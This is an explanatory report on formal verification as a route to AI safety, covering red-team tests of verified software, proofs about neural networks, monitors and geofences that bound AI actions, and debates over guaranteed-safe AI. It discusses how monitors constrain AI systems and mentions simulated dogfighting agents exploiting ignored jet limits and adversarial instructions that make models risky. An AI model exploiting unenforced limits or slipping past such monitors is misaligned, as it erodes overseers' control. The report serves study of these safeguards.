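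To learn as much in one week as the HACMS red team did in six, the red team would need to work six times as fast. The call also expects it to handle three to five blue teams at once. If it divided its people evenly among four systems, it would have to work 24 times as fast to match six weeks of a whole team's work on one system, though the HACMS red team also had several vehicles to attack. Preparing during the building weeks makes up some of the difference.

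AI may make up much more of the red team. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168, with no active defenders on the network. At that price, a red team can launch hundreds of attacks on every component in its week.

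But the blue teams can use similar models during the six weeks before. A competent blue team will already have removed the flaws such a model can find on its own, so running it again in week seven will add little. The red team will be most useful for questions that are hard to automate, such as whether the specification, unlike the HACMS geofence's, matches what people want.

The red team can ask those questions before the attack week, since it can read a draft specification on the first day. But if AI lets blue teams verify much larger systems, the red team may run out of time to understand what they proved. The proof about Signal already rested on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and one person would have to read 5,200 lines a day to finish them in five working days.

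ARIA could learn more from the one-week test if the red team also attacked an ordinary version of the same component. HACMS began with an attack on the unmodified vehicles, which gave a baseline for judging how much harder the later versions were to break. Without a similar comparison, nobody will know whether a verified SSH server that withstands the week of attacks is stronger than the usual one, which might have withstood them too.

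### Eight projects and no published results

ARIA has chosen teams but has said little about them. The programme page that Ammann oversees gives the number of security projects as eight and mentions the aims of containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to the programme's funding page in mid-November, the successful applicants were still to be announced "in the coming months".

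Eight teams is more than ARIA had planned for. In late November, ARIA's *Funding* was still advertising £20m and three to six blue teams. Eight blue teams at the minimum of £2.5m each would use the entire £20m and leave nothing for a red team. If one of the eight is the red team, the minimum total is £19.5m, just within the budget. Otherwise, some awards must be smaller than advertised or ARIA has added money.

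Unless ARIA raised the red team's budget, more blue teams would also mean less money for each assessment. Over seven cycles, the red team would carry out 35 assessments with five blue teams, at £57,000 to £86,000 each, or 56 with eight, at £36,000 to £54,000 each.

If the first teams started on schedule, the red team attacked their systems in the week of October 13, and the second attack week was due to begin on December 8. ARIA appears to have published no results from the first cycle and has not confirmed that it took place. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a second group of applicants was due to receive decisions by November 30, although ARIA had reserved the right to fund none of them.

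The call requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. The red team's reports should be clear enough to serve as an external record, but the call does not commit ARIA to publishing them. Outsiders know about the geofence and the communications flaws because of Draper's final report on HACMS, since neither appears in DARPA's case study.

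## What proofs about the surrounding software say about learned behavior

Safeguarded AI's security teams set out to prove properties of ordinary code. Even if they succeed completely, their proofs will add little to what is known about how a trained network behaves. The defense programs made more progress on that question, though less than the word "verified" suggests.

Suppose a drone has a neural network that reads camera images and tells the autopilot where to fly. Someone who calls this drone verified could mean any of four things:

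- The network cannot corrupt the autopilot or any other software.
- Whatever the network outputs, the drone stays within fixed limits, such as a maximum speed.
- The network's outputs are correct for every image in some mathematically described set.
- The drone's effects on the world are acceptable. It doesn't hit anyone, for example.

Isolation is the easiest of these to prove because the proof doesn't depend on training. seL4's theorems hold for any program inside a partition, whether a programmer wrote it or a training run produced it. But isolation doesn't restrict the messages a program is allowed to send, so a network with permission to steer can fly the drone into a wall without breaking the kernel's rules.

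Fixed limits hold only if the monitor is isolated from the network, since a network that could overwrite its monitor could ignore the limits. A drone that obeys every limit can still fly to the wrong place, so correctness needs a separate proof. Correct outputs lead to acceptable effects only if the images covered by that proof include what the camera will see, and if the definition of "correct" rules out harm.

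| Claim | Strongest evidence | What the evidence left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot corrupt other software | HACMS: proofs about seL4, plus attacks from inside a partition | Whether the isolated program works |
| Stays within fixed limits | Assured Autonomy: proofs about the program that decides when to stop the aircraft | Whether that program's measurements are right |
| Correct on modeled inputs | Assured Autonomy: a proof about a small TaxiNet and every image its generator can draw | Any other image |
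| Acceptable effects on the world | None | – |

The TaxiNet proof comes closest to the last row because it covers where the aircraft ends up, not just what the network estimates. But it relies on mathematical models of both the aircraft and the runway. The first Safeguarded AI plan, which included a gatekeeper, aimed for acceptable effects relative to a much richer world model, but ARIA cancelled the awards that would have tested the plan.

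### Learned pilots in a fighter jet

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE), which began in 2019, also put learned behavior into a more dangerous machine. Its challenge problem was the dogfight, close combat between aircraft. In August 2020, according to DARPA, AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot in a simulator.

The score was five to nil, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the agents had not yet learned the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, the rules for combat training, or the rules for where a pilot may use weapons. Breaking a simulated jet has no real consequences, so an agent that ignores the jet's limits has an advantage over a pilot who respects them out of habit.

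In December 2022, AI agents began flying a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose flight controls can take their commands. In September 2023, it spent two weeks in mock combat with an F-16 flown by a human, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first test of its kind. FLYING reports that the agents followed all the training rules. The Washington Times (2024), citing DARPA, reports that pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never switched the AI off during the dogfights.

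This is evidence for the second claim, fixed limits, but it comes from tests. DARPA's accounts describe flights and do not mention a proof about the agents. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights. Even if the pilots never had to take over and the flights were comparable, an agent that needed a pilot to take over on 13% of flights would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 21 without a takeover. That is a good result for an experiment, but it is far weaker evidence of safety than would be acceptable for an airliner.

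The rules were also convenient because they covered altitude, acceleration and the distance to another aircraft, all of which a jet can measure. The most important question about an armed aircraft, whether it attacks the right target, never came up because there was only one opponent and everyone knew which aircraft it was.

### Guarantees about what a model can do

In May 2024 DARPA announced AI Quantified (AIQ), the closest any of its programs has come to seeking proofs about language models. In the solicitation, DARPA asks for work that would "enable mathematical guarantees on performance of generative AI". The program's hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, is that combining mathematics with better measurement can guarantee when a capability will appear, when it won't, and why.

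DARPA complains that present methods resemble school quizzes. A model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) measured this for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When they replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, the model changed its prediction of what came next 21% of the time.

Ordinary statistics can already give limited guarantees about a model's performance. If a model gets 900 out of 1,000 randomly generated sums right, we can be 95% confident that it would get between 88% and 92% of further sums right, provided that the same program generates them. We can't infer from this how well it would do on sums written out in words or sums inside a tax question. GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* lists three levels of guarantee, covering specific problems,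 classes of problems and natural classes of problems. Natural classes are the hard part because nobody has a program that generates "questions people ask about tax".

DARPA's AIQ program has two kinds of team. One, led by people such as mathematicians and statisticians, develops the theory, and the other, which includes cognitive and behavioral scientists, tests it on large models (NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*). In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET and run the program's tests (Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025)). DARPA appears to have published no guarantee from AIQ so far.

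Success would matter most for correctness on modeled inputs. A guarantee that a model can do a task does not cover whether it will do it safely, and the task could be writing computer viruses. A guarantee that a capability is absent would be much more useful for safety. If someone could show that a model cannot help design a pathogen, however a user words the request, there would be less need to predict what users will do.

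### How large a network can anyone verify?

Verifying a network directly means proving something about its outputs for a whole range of inputs. The simplest method calculates a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. These ranges always contain the true values, but they are often too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so both results lie between −2 and 2. A third neuron adds the two results. The simple method gives this neuron a range of −4 to 4, but *x*₂ cancels out, leaving 2*x*₁, so the true range is −2 to 2.

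Better methods track how each neuron depends on the original inputs, and they give the exact result for this example. When their bounds are still too loose, they can split the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so a verifier can check the two cases separately. But if the bounds don't settle which case applies for 50 neurons, there could be a quadrillion combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

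An annual competition measures the state of the art in neural network verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Bak and Wehbe came second with a verifier they created over two months using Claude Code. The main track had 13 tools and 24 groups of problems in 2026, compared with eight teams and 16 groups in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

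A 94% success rate sounds as if the field had nearly finished, but the problems have to be ones that a tool might solve within minutes. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | What may vary | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Five numbers that describe the encounter | The advice is right in stated situations |
| TaxiNet, with its image generator and controller | 203,000 | Position, heading and two image variables | The output stays close to a simple formula |
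| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 numbers that summarize a sentence | The class stays the same under rewording |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 of its range | The label stays the same |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | The label stays the same |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest of these, but its 18 problems all concern small changes to particular pictures. The collision-avoidance network is 10,000 times smaller, but the properties checked on it would matter to a pilot. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still. The ones in that test had to be cut down to two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of pictures correctly.

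Accuracy is a problem even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One of the competition's image classifiers labels 57% of pictures correctly. A verifier can prove for only 35% of the pictures that the label stays correct when every pixel can change by up to about 3% of its range.

The sentence classifier seems the most relevant example for chatbots, since one version has to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. However, its proof starts from the 30 numbers that a separate, unverified language model produces from the sentence. The range of numbers to check is based on a collection of reworded sentences, so a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside it, just as a runway in the rain fell outside the TaxiNet proof.

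The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the tool written with Claude Code gave none. A tool that reports a property as proved doesn't yet have to supply a proof that another program can check, although the organizers want to require this eventually. The whole verifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which makes the assurance much weaker than for seL4 or the 123 libraries.

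Proofs about neural networks can repeat Bentley's mistake of idealizing how computers handle numbers. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The order of additions can therefore affect a network's output, and different chips may use different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that existing methods are generally not sound for networks as people run them, and that a fix would probably take a prohibitive amount of computation. The differences are usually tiny, but an attacker can search for cases where they are large.

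### Compared with a frontier language model

Developers rarely publish the size of leading language models, but the largest open models have about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers.

Research on real language models has so far covered only parts of small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained bounds on the behavior of attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, in the first two layers of GPT-2. For very small changes to the input, its method could certify 48% of one set of queries in the second layer, compared with 0.2% for an older method. Ladner and Althoff studied models with up to 2 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time, asking whether a simplified copy of a layer behaves like the original. They write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full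 model.

Making a verifier faster doesn't reduce the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier that examines the model's internals might avoid this, but only if someone can describe the relevant prompts with a rule the verifier can analyze.

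The most practical results cover only one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a test. The program explores possible responses, starting with the most likely, and adds up their probabilities. Suppose it has found complete responses that pass with a total probability of 55%, and others that fail with a total of 5%. The remaining 40% could pass or fail, so the true probability of passing is between 55% and 95%. Exploring more responses narrows this range.

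BEAVER works on models with up to 70 billion parameters because it only has to run the model, not analyze its neurons. Long answers are a problem, though. If the likeliest token at each step has a probability of 90%, the likeliest 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.003%, and the program would have to explore a huge number of answers to prove much. The method has been better at showing that models are risky than that they are safe. For each model and task that Wadhwa and colleagues tried, at least 42% of the adversarial instructions in their collection made the model risky, with 95% confidence.

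Wadhwa and colleagues tested for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language, using a computer program to determine what counted as each. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the program that judges the answers.

### A position and a sentence

A geofence avoids this difficulty because it defines harm as a position in space. Suppose a drone flies toward the boundary at 10 meters per second and can slow down by 5 meters per second every second, so it needs 10 meters to stop. A monitor that brakes a little earlier will keep the drone inside, without using any information about what the network detected or why it chose that direction. The monitor needs an accurate position, a good estimate of how hard the drone can brake, and a threshold for when to brake.

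A geofence works because someone decided beforehand that being inside the fence is acceptable and being outside is not. That decision can be wrong, as the HACMS red team showed when an aircraft violated the intention behind its geofence, and a drone can hurt people without leaving its area. But a computer can calculate, at the moment of action, whether the vehicle is about to cross the fence.

Text is different because the same words can help or harm. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask what dose of a common painkiller is fatal, and the correct answer is the same. A monitor that checks only the answer has to allow both or block both, so it gets one case wrong however accurate it is. Taking into account who is asking would require the world model to include people and their intentions. The harm also happens later and somewhere else, when the monitor can no longer prevent it.

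Code falls somewhere in between. A program's behavior is a mathematical object, so it is possible to prove that a translation from C to Rust preserves it, one of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues gave. But such a proof does not cover how the program is used. A program that encrypts every file on a disk could be part of a backup system or an extortion tool, and a proof that it encrypts correctly would be equally valid for both.

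Developers can still limit what a language model *does*. If an agent can pay only five approved suppliers, and no more than £1,000 a day in total, it can't lose more than £1,000 a day through that channel, whatever it writes. The payment system acts as the geofence, and proving that it enforces these limits is feasible with today's methods. Such limits work for narrow channels with a measurable effect, but email is not a narrow channel and its effects can't be measured in the same way.

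### The dispute over physical guarantees

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs would give no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He wrote that proofs are about symbols, not about the world. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified the design of the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself.

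Dickson's other main argument was about complexity. A proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything dangerous seems to require predicting what a new virus would do to a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The body has around 36 trillion cells, and simulating them would also require data on their initial state.

Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. For example, the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the temperature.

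Conservative assumptions work well for many machines. The designers of the HACMS ground vehicle could have assumed very weak brakes. At 20 meters per second, a vehicle that slows by 6 meters per second every second stops in 33 meters, while one that slows by only 2 needs 100. A proof that assumes the weaker brakes covers both, but it requires the vehicle to stay 100 meters away from everything. The assumption reduces the need for precise measurement, but someone still needs evidence that the brakes will always slow the vehicle by at least 2 meters per second every second.

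Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. A system would check whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the DNA if so. This would not require simulating a body. She accepts that the check would also block some useful gene therapies and that it is too hard at present. Dickson has the stronger argument. He had already pointed out that DNA can do harm without a virus if someone inserts it directly into a cell, and a virus that kills wheat would also pass the check. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

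Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, gave a simpler reply in a comment on Ammann's article. He would have a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. That seems achievable and would be valuable. But it is a fixed limit on the machine's output, like a geofence. It leaves the board to judge which sequences are harmful, and doesn't show that a new sequence could be proved harmless.

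Ammann also replies that nobody has to prove a controller is safe forever if a simpler backup can take over. It is enough to show repeatedly that the backup could still recover the situation over the next couple of steps. The taxiing aircraft worked roughly this way, but nothing can retrieve a dangerous recipe once a model has sent it to someone.

Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs but not with models or data, at least until it was too late to matter. The work on Signal showed that AI does help with proofs, but whether it will help with models or data in time to matter is still an open question.

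A proof doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one it describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These can identify the software but can't detect a worn brake pad, so physical systems will also need regular inspection. Airlines already inspect their aircraft, so this looks more like a cost than a fatal objection.

Some of Dickson's criticism applies better to an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, in which they discussed guarantees that an AI would never lie or escape. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, allow probabilities and uncertain models. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. She also writes that the guarantees are not about the weights of large models. The approach is best suited to well-understood systems such as power grids and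 supply chains.

With those concessions, the two sides disagree less about what can be proved than about how much it matters. Hatfield-Dodds complains in the comments that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are necessary. This objection still stands. Proofs about power grids would be worth having, but people worry most about systems that talk and write code.

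His claim that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is less convincing, because any guarantee depends on the world model staying accurate. He also called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration, which the second phase of ARIA's applications work might have provided.

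## Where the formal specifications came from

Much of the dispute over physical guarantees is about whether anyone can write down what counts as harm. The defense programs rarely had to define harm, because most of their specifications came from sources where correct behavior could be stated briefly or people already agreed on it.

| Source of the specification | Example | Who can say whether it is right |
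|---|---|---|
| Errors that nobody wants | No memory errors in the 123 libraries | Any programmer |
| Rules about which component may affect which | The HACMS camera software has no influence on flight | The system's designers |
| A new description by the proof team | seL4's account of what each kernel operation does | The kernel's developers |
| An existing mathematical meaning | CompCert's output behaves as the source program does | Experts on the programming language |
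| Published standards and observed practice | SafeDocs' rules for PDF files | An industry body |
| Interviews with practitioners | Safeguarded AI's work on drug supply chains | The practitioners, if they agree |

### Short or already agreed

The first two types in the table don't depend on what a program is for. All three properties that the Air Team proved for the HACMS quadcopter were of these types. One was memory safety, and the other two concerned which messages take effect.

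CompCert's developers also didn't have to specify what a program is for, since a compiler has to preserve a program's behavior whether or not that behavior is useful. The hard part is describing the programming language mathematically, but experts can do that once and use the description for every program written in the language.

seL4 needed a long specification, and its developers had to write it themselves. They had also designed the kernel, so when they were unsure what an operation should do, they could simply decide. They could then test the description by proving shorter statements about it. If it had let one program overwrite another's memory without permission, for example, the proof of integrity would have failed.

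The defense teams had more trouble when a requirement concerned the outside world, as with the HACMS geofence and TaxiNet's camera images.

### SafeDocs: rules that nobody had written down

DARPA's Safe Documents program (SafeDocs) ran from 2018 to 2023. Its main test case was PDF, a format with an official standard that much software does not strictly follow.

A parser is the code that reads a file and checks its structure. DARPA's 2018 call for proposals, *Safe Documents (SafeDocs)*, attributes over 80% of the vulnerabilities reported each year to code that handles input. HACMS had shown that teams could verify such code, but they first needed a precise specification. The PDF standard is 1,000 pages of English with more than 70 references to other documents, according to DARPA (2023).

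The standard also differs from practice. Popular viewers silently repair files that break its rules, because people will not keep a viewer that refuses to open their documents. These errors then effectively become part of the format. Programs may repair the same file differently, so an attacker can hide content that a virus scanner misses but another program reads.

One PDF rule is that a file labeled version 1.4 should not contain features introduced later. A SafeDocs team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked 995,289 files from the web, and Wyatt (2024) reports in *PDF versions* that 20.8% contained features newer than their label allowed. Users hardly notice, because most software ignores the label. A parser that enforced the rule would reject about a fifth of these files, but DARPA wanted SafeDocs parsers to reject fewer than 10% of harmless documents in the first phase, 1% in the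 second and 0.01% in the third.

DARPA asked teams to work out a file format's real rules from its standard, the behavior of existing software, and a large collection of files. The teams would then choose a "safe subset", a simpler set of rules that kept the features people need. Other teams would build verified parsers for the subset and translators to convert ordinary files into it.

To study existing software, Robinson, Li and colleagues (*Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex*, 2022) used 200,002 PDF files that experts had sorted into good and bad. They ran each file through 13 parsers with various settings and recorded which of 3,022 possible messages appeared. Bad files produced more messages, but the pattern of messages identified them much better than the number did. *Unsupervised clustering of file dialects according to monotonic decompositions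 of mixtures* (2023) used such patterns to find dialects, which are groups of files that follow similar unwritten rules. It reduced the 43 most common patterns to ten dialects. This saves experts time, but they must still decide which dialects to allow.

Trail of Bits' *Two New Tools that Tame the Treachery of Files* (2019) proposed a way to make that decision. It assumed that the unsafe parts of a format are those on which parsers disagree. This is a sensible starting point, but parsers can also agree on parts that are dangerous.

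### An ambiguity from 1993

Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes a gap in the PDF standard. A small image inside a PDF page comes with a list of settings, each of which may appear under its full name or an abbreviation, such as "Width" or "W". The standard had no rule for an image that listed the same setting under both names with different values.

Galois found the gap while rewriting PDF's definition in DaeDaLus, a language it had designed for the purpose. A DaeDaLus definition must determine whether any given file belongs to the format. The programmers wanted to simplify theirs by treating the two names as one, but realized that the standard did not specify whether they could. They made a test file with eight images and opened it in six well-known viewers, which displayed it very differently. The ambiguity had existed since the first version of PDF in 1993.

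Software could reasonably reject such files, use whichever value comes last, or always prefer the full name. A working group of the PDF Association, the industry body for the format, decided instead that the abbreviation takes precedence. According to Galois, a good rule describes what many programs already do and is simple enough for the others to adopt.

By June 2023 the SafeDocs teams had filed 117 corrections to the PDF standard, and the International Organization for Standardization had approved solutions to 88 of them. The PDF Association had also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable definition of the objects a PDF file can contain. In 2021 the model covered 514 kinds of object and more than 5,000 rules, and work on it had already led to changes that brought the standard closer to actual practice (PDF Association, 2021). In *Arlington PDF Model*, the PDF Association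 tells developers to use the model alongside the English standard, not in place of it.

Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues built a reference PDF parser with the PDF Association. They report in *Daedalus* (2024) that a red team attacked several PDF parsers and found defects in all but this one. The result is good evidence for generating parsers from a formal definition, but it doesn't show whether the definition fits the files people use. DARPA's 2023 summary gives no figure for how many harmless documents the new parsers reject.

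In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, the program manager, Bratus, advises designers of data formats to write a complete model, generate the parser from it and treat every deviation as a fatal error. This is good advice for a new format, but PDF was designed decades earlier.

SafeDocs had advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI safety. Researchers could test a proposed rule on millions of real files, and a standards body could settle disagreements. Observed practice was also a good guide to what people wanted, because a format works if everyone interprets it in the same way. It would be a poorer guide for a power grid, because operating records show how often blackouts happen but not what rate is acceptable.

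### Asking practitioners

Some rules are known to people but not written down. HASH's team in Safeguarded AI interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. According to Ammann's programme page, the team then built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for verified AI.

Interviews can uncover information that no database contains, such as which delays a planner regards as routine and which threaten patients. They are probably more useful for learning how a supply chain works than for setting limits on risk. A manufacturer may want to hold less stock than a hospital pharmacist does, even when both describe the process accurately. The team could then build an agreed world model and still have no agreed safety specification. ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications, so the supply-chain team may never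 have to turn its interviews into a specification that a working controller must meet.

### A limit on blackouts, written as a formula

Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid, and the requirement is that it must not add more than a small amount to the probability of a blackout, compared with taking no action. For every starting state *s* in a set *S*, this means:

P(*B* within *T* | *s*, AI acts, *M*) − P(*B* within *T* | *s*, no action, *M*) ≤ δ

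Here *B* is a blackout, *T* is a period of time, *M* is the world model that supplies the probabilities, and δ is the limit. The formula is precise enough for a verifier only after someone has defined every part of it.

| Part of the formula | What someone has to settle | Model or value judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | How many homes lose power, for how long, and whether deliberate cuts that protect the rest of the grid count | Value |
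| *T* | Whether to count only immediate effects or also slow ones, such as wear on equipment | Both |
| *S* | Whether the guarantee covers rare storms, cyberattacks and wars | Both |
| *M* | How demand, weather, equipment and people behave | Model |
| AI acts | Whether indirect effects count, such as human operators losing their skills | Both |
| No action | Whether the controls stay frozen, older software takes over, or people run the grid | Both |
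| P | Whether to average over competing models or use the most pessimistic | Both |
| The subtraction | Whether blackouts the AI prevents can offset those it causes | Value |
| δ | How much extra risk is acceptable, and who bears it | Value |

Some of these choices can reverse the verdict. Suppose a large power station has just failed, and the risk of a blackout is 30% if the controls stay frozen, 1% if human operators respond and 5% if the AI responds. The AI lowers the risk by 25 percentage points compared with frozen controls, but raises it by 4 points compared with human operators.

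The subtraction matters just as much, because it lets blackouts the AI prevents offset those it causes. Suppose there would be 10 blackouts in 10,000 days without the AI, and that the AI prevents 8 of them but causes 5 others. The total falls to 7, so the AI meets the specification even if δ is zero. But if the rule counts only blackouts that would not have happened otherwise, as in Dalrymple's example of injuries, the AI has caused 5. Grid managers might prefer to count the total, but people who lost power because of the AI might disagree.

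How strict the limit is depends on the period it covers. With a δ of 0.001% per hour, the added risk could reach almost 9% over the 8,760 hours in a year. A single limit for the whole grid would also let the AI concentrate the risk in one town.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalize in general. They suggest defining harm for a particular context, as this formula does, or using several specifications at once. They also mention societal risk curves, which set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A curve would avoid applying the same limit to harm to a village and harm to a country, but people would have to agree on many limits instead of one.

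More data would improve the world model, although engineers could never directly observe what would have happened on the same day without the AI. No amount of data would settle the value judgments. By contrast, memory safety involves only one of the choices in the table, a model of the computer.

### Turning intentions into specifications

AI may help people write specifications as well as proofs. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what users mean and what programs do. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. A language model will choose one meaning and write plausible code for it.

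Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, proposes a range of specifications, from a few tests to complete definitions that a tool can use to generate the code. The main obstacle is that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Software can still detect some bad specifications by checking whether they accept known correct answers and what share of deliberately altered answers they reject.

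One of his examples is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepts the right answer, 2, 3. Of four wrong answers, it rejects two (2, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 3) but accepts the other two (2 alone and an empty list). Expert reviewers had rated this specification strong, but an automatic check found the flaw. Requiring the result to also contain every shared element fixes it.

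Lahiri's group also built TiCoder, which has a language model write several versions of a program and then looks for inputs for which the versions give different outputs. The user sees a possible output for such an input and marks it as correct or incorrect. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged from 40% to 84%. The effect was large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

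Results on larger software are more mixed. Specifications written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs collected from large Java projects. The AI system 3DGen translated the prose of internet standards into formal definitions and generated verified parsers for 20 network formats. SafeDocs teams had done similar work largely by hand, which suggests that AI could greatly reduce the work of turning standards into specifications.

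Other researchers are working on requirements for machines. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tests whether ordinary language models can translate free-form requirements into a logic for statements about time, such as "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve eventually closes". In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), language models extract individual requirements from a document, set aside those that nobody could verify with the available model of the system, and translate the rest. The paper reports good results on three cases. Engineers should read the rejected requirements as carefully as the translated ones, since the rejected ones are likely to include a vague requirement about harm.

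TiCoder's method could also help with the blackout formula. Researchers could show people two controllers, one that causes no blackouts and another that causes 5 but prevents 8, and ask which is acceptable. This would reveal choices that the people who wrote the specification had not noticed. The developers in Lahiri's study only had to decide what they themselves wanted, but millions of people depend on a grid, and their answers will conflict.

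### When there is no specification to recover

These methods assume that somebody has an intention to formalize, which may be only partly true for most existing software. Programmers decide what should happen in ordinary cases and never think about many of the others. A specification recovered from the code would then describe what the program happens to do, bugs included. Bratus makes the related point that without a model of the data, automatic code analysis has to rely on guesses about which properties people want and which are incidental. Lahiri says that older tools, which infer rules from a program's runs, cannot capture intentions beyond the observed behavior.

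People can make a rule where they find none, as the PDF working group did. This works if someone has the authority to decide and others will follow. A company can do this for its own software, but its customers may rely on the behavior it wants to forbid.

Lahiri answers that a partial specification is still useful. A team can begin by specifying the few cases where interpretations differ and add more if the software is important enough. The bugs that Claude found while proving the 123 libraries free of crashes support this view.

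An existing program's behavior can also serve as the specification, as in a translation from C to Rust. The new version then keeps the old bugs, but also the behavior users depend on. The objection is convincing against complete specifications for ordinary software, but not against limited ones.

The problem is worse for AI agents. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes them as programmable systems whose programming model is "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified". It proposes specifications that combine formal logic with conditions written in ordinary language. A rule such as "ask before deleting anything important" could then be part of a specification, but a person or model would still have to judge what is important each time the agent acts.

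## Who judged the results, when projects were stopped and what programs cost

People who write a specification often miss what it leaves out, so DARPA and ARIA have usually asked someone other than the builders to test the result. But the same agency also paid the testers, and it had its own reasons to want a success.

### Independent of the builders, not of the sponsor

The programs differed mainly in what the testers could see and what outsiders could read afterward.

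| Program | Who tested the results | What the testers could see | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | A hired red team | Design meetings and source code | The red team's final report |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | The organizers, with a formula | The planted flaws and all submissions | Scoring rules and contest data |
| AI Cyber Challenge | The organizers, with a formula | The planted flaws and all submissions | Scoring rules and the finalists' code |
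| Assured Autonomy | Mostly the research teams | Varied; Boeing did not tell Berkeley which images it had trained on | Research papers |
| Safeguarded AI's security projects | A hired red team | All work during the building weeks | Specifications and proofs, but not necessarily the red team's reports |

Evaluators rarely lacked access. Publishing their reports matters more, because a sponsor's summary tends to be more favorable than the evaluator's report, as DARPA's account of HACMS was.

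The AI Cyber Challenge handled publication best. According to DARPA (2024), finalists had to agree to release their systems as open-source software before they could accept prizes or compete in the final. Getting agreement in advance was sensible, since a team that has just done badly has little reason to publish its code. ARIA could put a similar condition in its red team's contract, with publication delayed a few months so that the blue teams can first fix the flaws it finds.

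### A bounty on four secure processors

DARPA tried a much wider test in 2020. Its SSITH program (System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware) had been paying since 2017 for processors that block common attacks even when the software running on them has flaws. From July to October 2020, DARPA invited outsiders to attack the prototypes and offered cash for the flaws they found, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. DARPA (2020) describes the four designs:

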